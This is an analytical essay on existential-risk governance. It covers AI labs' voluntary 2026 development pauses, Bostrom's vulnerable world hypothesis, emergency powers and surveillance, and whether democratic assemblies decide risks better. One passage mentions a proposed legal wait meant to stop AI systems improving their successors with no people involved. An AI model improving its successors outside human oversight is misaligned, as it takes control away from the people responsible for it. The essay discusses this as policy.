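OpenAI's pauses look mostly like self-protection. A company that sells a model which attacks strangers' computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote Nick Reese, a former American security official who would like AI companies to measure success as airlines do, by the absence of crashes. That would be a great improvement, but it wouldn't commit the companies to any limit on AI development once a fault is fixed, just as grounding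 a faulty aircraft doesn't commit an airline to flying less after the repair.

The companies went further on 12 September, when the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take without its rivals. Huamani and Chan listed competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to the other two proposals.

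### A six-week delay

Amodei (2026) announced the most deliberate pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay was for better security and alignment and was not caused by an incident. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

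Anthropic's pause seems to involve some real sacrifices. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. But smaller research projects are continuing, so the company expects to recover part of the lost time.

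A sceptical blogger finds the announcement much less impressive. In techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, the main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic had joined the stock market eleven days before the essay appeared, it had released new models ten days before that, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news. (A stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.)

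The blogger believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The company's stated reason was protection against theft. Thieves who copied the model would harm Anthropic as well as everyone else, so the delay can be sincere and still serve the company's interests.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is better evidence of sacrifice. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. Anthropic began holding back this valuable product in February, the same month it weakened its formal promise to pause. Its written pledges were a poor guide to its behaviour, which gives little reassurance to anyone who has to rely on the next one.

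### From delay to rules

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei now wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, to prevent AI systems from improving their successors with no people involved. A developer that finished three such models a year would go 42 days without using its newest model for this research under Anthropic's rule, and 270 days under a 90-day law. It could still use older models, so the law would slow the research without stopping it. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

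Neither company proposes a halt. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. He thinks people can't prevent powerful AI from being built, but that its risks depend on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagrees about the second part. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need a deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. His plan answers Dafoe better than a permanent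 American ban would, because it accounts for competition and aims to change China's choice. Its weakness is that nobody knows how China would respond, and the United States would lose part of its lead during the pause.

No law or treaty required the pauses in 2026, and no rival had to give up anything in return, so they were not political restraint of the kind the superpowers accepted in 1963. The White House accord does little to change this, because the milestones that CNA lists do not limit the speed of development. Still, the companies slowed down while competing fiercely, which counts against the view that competition makes delay impossible.

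Voluntary delays can lead to lasting rules. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms asked their colleagues to put off some experiments until a conference could discuss the dangers. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) reports that, as far as anyone can know, the scientists complied. The conference met at Asilomar in California the next year and recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments. Its recommendations became the basis for much of the regulation that followed in the United States and elsewhere.

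Sundaram also raises the suspicion that the scientists wanted to prevent tougher rules from outside. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a few lawyers and one bioethicist. Even if they did want that, regulators were able to use the delay, so a pause that begins as self-protection can still lead to public rules. Congress could use the AI companies' pauses in the same way.

But the Asilomar agenda left out biological warfare. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, which would apply the new techniques to weapons. A slowdown that covered only American AI companies would have a similar gap if armies or foreign developers carried on.

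## Whether emergency powers and surveillance make people safer

If one person could build a banned weapon at home, enforcing the ban might mean watching everyone all the time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what kind of invention would make such surveillance necessary. Critics often cite the paper as evidence that the field's advice could lead to tyranny.

### The urn of inventions

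Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy, and that people cannot un-invent a technology once they have it.

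Nick Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have guessed the reason. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, the police would have raided homes to seize glass.

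Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, or cooperate with each other when their own security is at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

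He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could exploit this condition:

| Type | Example | What goes wrong | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
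| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment or other new technology has a hidden danger | More caution, which may not be enough |

Bostrom says that stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he would give up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also doubts that making people less destructive would help much against weapons that are easy to make. Suppose governments halved the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one such person, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. Halving the number helps only if the original number was enough and half of it isn't. On a scale where each step is ten times the last, halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a step. If the threshold is equally likely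 to lie anywhere across six steps, the chance that it falls in that gap is 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5%. Bostrom's own rough figure is 5% or 10%.

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he deliberately gives an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". Software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officials could then question the wearer or send the police. Such a system would take years to build, while a blogger might turn a published experiment into instructions for mass murder within days. So he suggests governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused.

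If such a weapon existed, this argument would be hard to answer. Police usually investigate crimes after they happen, which is too late if one crime can kill billions. But Robin Hanson, an American economist, writes in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that people make bad policy when they reason from extreme cases. The lack of evidence for such a trend is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out a single unprecedented invention.

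### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom's claim is conditional. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He also says he doesn't judge whether the arguments for surveillance and global governance outweigh those against.

Cremer and Kemp nevertheless call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution", and Hobson and Corry write that he advocates extensive exceptional measures. Cremer and Kemp defend their reading by noting that he published in a policy journal, listed policy implications and promoted the idea in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views.

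"Preferred" overstates Bostrom's position. For the near future, he suggests much milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone. But he also argues that his hypothesis should make people more favourable to stronger surveillance and global governance than they were before, and he tells readers with influence over either to consider that fundamental changes may be the only general protection.

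Bostrom does warn that better surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and he repeats his older worry about a world government that goes bad. He accepts that even an unused system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". But he says little about how large these dangers are, on the grounds that people already know about them. A minister who read the paper would find a detailed case for the powers and a short warning against them. In a passage more alarming than most of the critics' summaries, Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would theoretically be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

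Surveilling citizens also does little to restrain dangerous governments. Bostrom accepts that surveillance might even make war between states worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Cremer and Kemp add that the armies, states and technology firms that create the main hazards are often the ones that control the surveillance. The freedom tags would therefore work better against lone destroyers, who don't yet have weapons that could end civilisation, than against the governments that already have them.

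### The stomp reflex

Kemp gave the name "stomp reflex" to governments' habit of using disasters to extend their authority. He set out the idea in a BBC Future essay, which CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) introduces. Rafael Trujillo, for example, had only just become president of the Dominican Republic when a hurricane wrecked the capital. He declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and dominated the country until his assassination in 1961.

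The best statistical evidence comes from *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), a study of natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. The two economists scored each constitution by how easily the executive could declare an emergency and what powers it would gain, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. Disasters killed more people where the executive stood to gain more power, even allowing for the number of people affected.

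Cremer and Kemp describe this as a finding about emergency provisions that executives use, but the score measures what constitutions allow. The study also can't show that the provisions caused the deaths, because badly governed countries may have both sweeping emergency clauses and weak buildings. The number of people affected is a crude measure of severity, since one earthquake may destroy a million people's homes while another only cuts off their water. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, report the same result, but no other team has confirmed it yet.

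The economists did not expect this result, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. That explains the loss of rights better than it explains the deaths, because a president can seize power and still send rescue boats. Censorship might help explain the deaths, since ministers who silence reporters may not learn which villages need help. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, so their findings can't simply mean that strong executives are dangerous.

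Another possible explanation is "elite panic". Cremer and Kemp cite the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, who argued in 2008 that officials often fear public panic, and sometimes cause it or panic themselves. Disaster researchers have found since the 1950s that survivors mostly stay fairly calm and help one another. Two days after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered most of the police to stop rescuing people and deal with looters. Officials had repeated rumours of mass violence that later proved largely false. That week, police officers shot at unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge and killed two of them.

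Katrina shows that elite panic can kill people, but not how often it happens. Researchers pay more attention to disasters in which officials behaved badly than to orderly evacuations.

### One person and the bomb

Cremer and Kemp consider nuclear weapons the best test of how governments respond to an existential threat. They cite the literary scholar Elaine Scarry, who argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that a president's power to launch a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval is incompatible with democracy and with the American constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes.

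But presidential control began partly as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express approval. The rule protects people from a reckless general but not from a reckless president. Presidential control was also weaker in practice than the word "monarchy" suggests. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who claimed that for part of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several ranks down the chain of command. He also cites reports that the plotters of the August 1991 coup at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

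The usual reason for letting a president alone order a nuclear strike is speed, since Congress couldn't debate while missiles were in the air. This reason is much weaker when the president would be starting the nuclear war. American submarines could still retaliate after an attack, so requiring someone else's consent to strike first would leave most of the deterrent in place. Some allies would object, because the United States has promised to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary, even against a conventional invasion.

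The bomb also brought much more secrecy. Cremer and Kemp, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, argue that this secrecy weakened democratic control and did little to stop the weapons from spreading. The Soviet case mostly supports them. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped Soviet scientists, but Bostrom reports that the Soviets would have built a bomb within another year or two without that help. Secrecy may have hindered poorer states and terrorists more than it hindered the Soviets, though the difficulty of making bomb material was probably a bigger obstacle for them.

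### Watching everyone

Cremer and Kemp say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They are right about the best-known bulk programme, in which the National Security Agency collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls for years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog that could read classified files, could not identify any threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

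Their other example, PRISM, supports their argument less well. It lets the agency obtain foreign targets' messages from American internet companies. Cremer and Kemp connect it with the Patriot Act of 2001, but its main legal basis is a 2008 law. In July 2014, the same watchdog judged surveillance under that law valuable and counted about 30 cases in which it had revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots. In 2009, agents watching an al-Qaeda contact's email address intercepted a message from Najibullah Zazi, which helped to expose his plan to bomb the New York subway. The programme also collects many innocent people's messages, but it starts with particular suspects rather than the whole population.

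An invented example shows why watching everyone is so much harder. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or one in a million, would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom finds a higher proportion plausible. Suppose also that a screening system catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which is far better than anyone could expect from software used to guess people's intentions.

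The system correctly flags 7,920 dangerous people. It also flags about 8 million harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 for every dangerous person. Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. This system's ratio is about ten times higher. Locking up everyone it flagged would add about 8 million people to the roughly 11 million now in the world's prisons.

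The system also misses 80 dangerous people. Catching the others might be enough if a weapon needed hundreds of users to devastate civilisation, but if one user could kill billions, the system would probably fail despite all its false alarms.

Whether such surveillance is acceptable depends partly on what happens to the people it flags. Eight million false alarms might be tolerable if an official only phones people to ask a few questions, but if those flagged are imprisoned, even a tiny error rate leads to mass injustice.

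### Pandemic powers

According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, 99 governments gave themselves exceptional powers by declaring states of emergency during the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020. In August 2021, when Kemp discussed the subject on Australian radio, CSER reported a common worry that rules governments had introduced for extraordinary circumstances might become normal.

Some emergency powers did last. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. That power ended in June, but the government declared a new emergency in November. In May 2022, shortly before the pandemic emergency was due to expire, it declared another over the war in Ukraine.

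Many other powers lapsed, but a power can do lasting harm even if it ends on time. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it, as the law had provided. Thailand ended its emergency decree that September, but by then prosecutors had used it against more than a thousand protesters.

Singapore's contact-tracing system shows how the purpose of surveillance can change. The government had assured people that it would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021, it admitted that the police could also use the data in criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police use to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism. Singapore later shut the system down.

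A government can take strong measures quickly while its opponents scrutinise them, as New Zealand showed during the pandemic. It imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns, but the leader of the opposition chaired the committee that questioned ministers while parliament was suspended. The High Court later ruled that the order to stay at home had been justified but unlawful for its first nine days. Fewer New Zealanders than usual died in 2020, though the country's remoteness may have helped, so its success doesn't prove that oversight saves lives. Seraphine Maerz and colleagues compared many countries in 2020 and found no evidence that violating democratic standards had improved public health. Their comparison covered only the start of the pandemic, and some autocracies were probably hiding deaths.

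### Which safeguards would help?

Most democracies allow emergency powers only if the emergency is real and clear, the measures are proportionate, and they last for a limited period subject to parliamentary review (Shea, *Living in a perpetual state of emergency*).

These conditions help less than one might hope. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that where emergencies are easier to declare, governments declare more of them over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. Perhaps a government that fears losing power will follow almost any procedure to keep it. Governments also break the rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about one in seven. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did.

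Surprisingly, unlawful emergencies were more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. A stricter constitution gives governments more rules to break, so this doesn't show that requiring the extra approval makes them behave worse. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found more unlawful emergencies where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one, which is harder to explain this way.

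An emergency power that lapses unless the legislature renews it is much safer than one that the government can extend by itself. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and the one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress can end an emergency against the president's wishes only if it has the votes to override a veto. South Korea's president, by contrast, must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, which is why the vote in December 2024 could end Yoon's attempt within hours.

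The most useful safeguard for surveillance is probably to screen a smaller group. Suppose that 100,000 people in the invented example work with the most dangerous viruses, and 10 of them are would-be destroyers. The same screening system would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 100, or ten harmless people for each dangerous one instead of a thousand. Investigators could interview everyone flagged before anyone lost a job. Narrow screening works only while the danger stays inside the laboratories, which is another reason to keep the equipment there.

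A second, independent check would help too. If it were as accurate as the first, it would reduce the 8 million false alarms in the worldwide example to about 8,000, roughly one for each dangerous person. In practice the two checks would often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a chemistry teacher who writes crime novels.

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard, in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and officials see only the information they need. This would stop one corrupt officer from spying on an ex-wife, but it would offer much less protection against a government that controlled all the parties, especially a world government with no rivals to restrain it.

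## Whether democratic decisions would be safer

Before a government builds a surveillance system like the one Bostrom imagined, someone has to decide whether the danger justifies it. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to make such decisions. They would put the field's policy proposals to deliberative assemblies and then wait for the approval of a wider public. They give three reasons:

1. The people who bear a risk should decide whether to take it.
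2. Large and varied groups judge hard questions better than a few experts do.
3. Voters will refuse extreme measures, such as sacrificing living people for a slightly better chance of a splendid future.

The claim about who bears the risk is about fairness. It could be right even if the public chose badly, much as a patient is entitled to refuse an operation that would save her life.

The principle is also hard to apply, because no existing electorate matches the people at risk. If Americans approved a dangerous AI project in a referendum, about 4% of humanity would have imposed the risk on the other 96%. Children and people not yet born would have no vote either. The principle is therefore a better argument for something like the global assemblies that Cremer and Kemp mention than for national elections. It may work best as an objection to cases like the particle collider, in which a few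 physicists accepted a risk on everyone's behalf.

### Landemore and the diversity theorem

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has made the best-known case that democracies judge better. Landemore (2012) argues in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* that the quality of democratic decisions depends more on cognitive diversity than on individual ability. Cognitive diversity means that people understand the world through different models, so they notice different problems and make different predictions. A country can't know which problems it will face in twenty years, so it can't pick the right experts in advance. The safest way to have the right ideas available is to include everyone on equal terms, or a random sample when there are too many people to include.

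Much of her argument relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, which people usually sum up as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023) gives a small numerical example in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that can be told as a story about three engineers improving a laboratory's air system. The four possible designs are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The first engineer can turn the 25-point design into the 50-point one, and the 75 into the 100, but she can't improve the 50. The second can only turn the 50 into the 75, and the third can only turn the 25 into the 50.

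The first engineer is the best on average. But ten copies of her, starting with the 25-point design, would all get stuck at 50. If she works with the second engineer, he takes the design from 50 to 75 and she finishes it.

Hong and Page's result requires several conditions:

- Everyone agrees which solutions are better, and no two are equally good. (Hong and Page left out the second part, but the proof needs it.)
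- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- Everyone working alone sometimes fails to reach the best solution.
- Whenever the group is short of the best solution, someone in the pool can improve on what it has.
- One person is the best on average, and several copies of the same person do no better than one.

If these conditions hold, a large enough group drawn at random from the pool will almost certainly beat an equally large group of top performers.

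In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that this result does little more than restate its conditions. Suppose there are six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die, and each throw adds a copy of the matching solver to a group. After 50 throws, the group will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the 50 best performers are kept, they will almost certainly be copies of the same solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. It is unsurprising that all six together outperform one of them. The example also differs from real hiring, because an employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, and 50 real people would divide up the work.

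Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten randomly chosen search programs beat the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced the result but found that the ten programs that differed most from one another, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that randomness had helped and that diversity might have had nothing to do with it. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the measure was flawed and that, with a better one, diversity would again explain the result.

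Hong and Page's theorem fits existential risk especially poorly. Cremer and Kemp cite it as showing that gains from diversity outweigh gains from individual accuracy. But Hong and Page assume that everyone agrees on which outcomes are better, while Cremer and Kemp want democracy largely because people don't agree on that. If one person dreads a billion years without new technology and another would enjoy them, the two can't take turns improving the same plan.

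*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem also can't apply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to ban an experiment. The theorem requires everyone in the pool to fail sometimes, and it requires someone to be able to move from a wrong option to a better one. These requirements conflict when there are only two options, because anyone who can move from the wrong one to the right one also stays with the right one when starting there, and so never fails.

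None of this shows that experts should decide alone. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, but he does so by changing the assumptions, and he accepts that diversity is an important factor. Landemore (2013) herself calls her argument purely a priori and says that applying it to real democracies would take more work. The sensible part of the idea is that a group of similar experts may all miss the same thing. That is a good reason to add other kinds of people, but it doesn't establish how many are needed or how much they need to know.

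### A hundred and one voters

Landemore also relies on majority voting, for which there is an older and sounder piece of mathematics. The Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two options, one of which is right, and that each voter has the same chance of choosing it independently of the others. A majority is then right with these probabilities:

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 voters | Majority of 1,001 voters |
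|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |

A large electorate is therefore almost certain to decide correctly if each member is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to decide wrongly if the reverse is true.

People can sometimes find out which row of the table applies to them. For example, voters who have lived through several recessions have some evidence about which policies end them. But humans have never gone extinct, so neither voters nor experts can check whether they are right 55% or 45% of the time about how to prevent extinction.

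Independence is just as important. If all 101 voters follow one newspaper that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time. The same is true of 101 researchers who trained at the same few institutes and read the same few books. This is a better argument for widening the field than the diversity theorem, because it only requires newcomers to make different mistakes from the people already there, not to be cleverer than them.

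### Voters reward relief

Even voters who judge well may give politicians bad incentives. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in 3,141 counties. They followed each county over time and allowed for national swings. The president's party won more votes in counties that had received disaster relief, but it won no extra votes for spending on preparation, such as flood protection.

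Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimate that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and depreciation. Governments seem to have spent money where it won votes. For every dollar of relief, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparation in the three years before the 1988 election, but only 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election.

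The $15 is an average, so the next project might save less than those the government had already chosen. Relief also went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party. This makes cause and effect harder to separate, although Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in his newsletter that existential risk has the same problem. Politicians can claim credit for responding to a crisis but hardly ever for preventing one, he writes, because voters rarely ask what would have happened otherwise. He adds that few organised interests care about such distant dangers, which leaves a handful of rich people with outsized influence over the debate. If he is right, the field depends on a few donors partly because democratic politics does so little to reward prevention.

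Elected governments have even less incentive to prevent extinction than to prevent floods. A president who neglects flood defences can still win votes by sending help afterwards, and may learn from the damage. After an extinction, nobody would be left to receive help, learn from the disaster or vote the government out.

Other researchers have a better opinion of voters. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) summarises Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino's research on why Americans oppose spending on disaster preparation. People seemed to oppose it because they lacked information about its advantages over relief, or had misconceptions about them, not because they lacked personal experience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public interest in preparation.

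Surveys and election results can differ because a person may sincerely support flood defences but base their vote on petrol prices. But if misinformation is a large part of the problem, the problem should shrink when citizens have time to learn about the subject, which is the idea behind deliberative assemblies.

### Do voters refuse extreme measures?

Cremer and Kemp are surely right that ordinary citizens would be extremely unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people to improve the odds of a techno-utopia very slightly. They also report that the public has little support for using nuclear weapons, but the evidence on that is much less reassuring.

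Public support for using nuclear weapons depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2019 Red Cross survey of about 16,000 young adults in 16 countries, 84% said that using nuclear weapons was never acceptable. But for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war in which Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier and a ground invasion has stalled. The president can continue the invasion, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill 100,000 civilians.

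About 56% of the respondents preferred the bomb. Sagan and Valentino told another group that it would kill 2 million civilians, and about 48% still preferred it. Around six in ten said they would approve if the president used it.

In an earlier experiment with Daryl Press, they asked about destroying a terrorist laboratory in Syria. Fewer than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Many people's objection to nuclear weapons therefore seems to be practical and to weaken when the weapons look useful.

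Cremer and Kemp could answer that the respondents read a short story and ticked a box, which isn't deliberation. That is fair, and nobody knows how they would have voted after a weekend with historians, generals and Iranian doctors. But most voters in a real crisis would also have only a few news reports to go on. The respondents were willing to sacrifice foreigners who had no say to protect their own soldiers, so voters may be a good safeguard against measures that would kill them but not against measures that would kill other people.

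Caution can do harm too. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that citizens are far too risk-averse about nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors, with broad public support. It burned more coal as a result, and Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

### Democracies and autocracies

Cremer and Kemp also point to the record of democracies on famine and war. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. China's famine of 1959–61 killed at least 15 million people, and probably many more, while officials hid the failure of their policies. Independent India has had no famine on that scale. It has had a great deal of chronic malnutrition, though, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that democracy doesn't prevent this.

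This fits the disaster study rather well. A famine is visible and fast, so reporters can photograph it and voters can punish ministers who fail to send food. Malnutrition kills slowly and is harder to see, and most existential risks are even less visible to voters. Democracies' record on famine is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle existential risks.

Researchers usually find that democracies very rarely fight one another. But democracies have fought many wars against other kinds of states, and the only government to use nuclear weapons in war was a democracy. Cremer and Kemp cite research by Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues that links women's suffrage to less violent conflict, which would count in favour of widening the electorate further. The effect of women's votes is difficult to separate from that of other changes in the same countries during the same decades.

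The evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic is mixed. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found that trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates, while a country's level of democracy made little difference. China kept deaths very low for almost three years, then abruptly dropped its restrictions in December 2022. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the next five weeks, while outside researchers estimated well over a million deaths. An autocracy can impose a policy, including a bad one, more thoroughly than a democracy can, and can hide the results for longer.

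### What people say about extinction and AI

Giving the public control might also change what the field works on. Nathan and Hyams cite research suggesting that people don't regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some would survive, and don't expect an existential catastrophe in the next 500 years. Cremer and Kemp warn that answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. But if the results hold, an assembly might move money from preventing extinction towards preventing lesser catastrophes. Many people would find that reasonable, though total utilitarians would consider it a terrible mistake.

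Public opinion on AI is closer to the field's views. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In an autumn survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they could prove it safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, so its wording deserves more suspicion than Gallup's.

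These majorities are large, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to answer as they did. Voters who want slower AI may still choose a candidate for other reasons, and a politician who knows this can safely ignore their views on AI. The surveys are still evidence against the idea that American politicians leave AI lightly regulated because the public demands it.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

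In an assembly chosen by lot, citizens hear from experts, discuss an issue for several weekends and make recommendations. Kemp, Xu and colleagues want assessments of catastrophic climate risk to feed into methods like this. Governments have tried such methods most seriously on climate.

France set up its climate convention in 2019, after the yellow vest protests. Its 150 members agreed on 149 proposals, including a law against ecocide. President Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, the regulators or a referendum. He immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and the government and parliament weakened many others, such as the ecocide proposal, which became a lesser offence. In early 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

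Ireland did better with a more modest exercise. In 2017, 99 citizens spent two weekends on climate change and produced 13 recommendations. Four fifths of the citizens said they were willing to pay higher taxes on their own carbon-intensive activities. A parliamentary committee took up their report, and the government later legislated for a carbon tax that rises every year until 2030. But it did not adopt the tax on farm emissions that 89% of the citizens had supported.

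Both assemblies asked for more climate action than their governments were willing to take, which supports Cremer and Kemp's view that deliberation makes citizens more willing to act. Deliberation may not have this effect on every topic. When Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries in 2023 to discuss chatbots, the American participants ended slightly more favourable to AI than they started. A company that sponsors a discussion of its own product has an interest in the result, so an assembly on AI would need someone else to choose the questions and the experts.

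A small assembly can also miss small groups. If one person in a hundred has a relevant experience, a random assembly of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody who has it. Organisers can reserve seats for people they know they need, but part of the appeal of a random draw is that nobody has to know in advance whose experience will be relevant.

### Speaking for the future

Tyler John and William MacAskill, philosophers associated with longtermism, proposed institutions for future generations in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). They suggested research bodies inside government, compulsory assessments of how new laws would affect future people, and permanent citizens' assemblies with a mandate to represent them. Their boldest idea was a chamber of parliament devoted to future generations.

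A chamber representing future generations would answer the complaint that the unborn have no vote. But its members would have to guess what future people will want, and those people couldn't tell them whether they had guessed right. A longtermist would probably guess differently from a farmer. Choosing the members by lot would at least prevent them from all coming from one school of thought.

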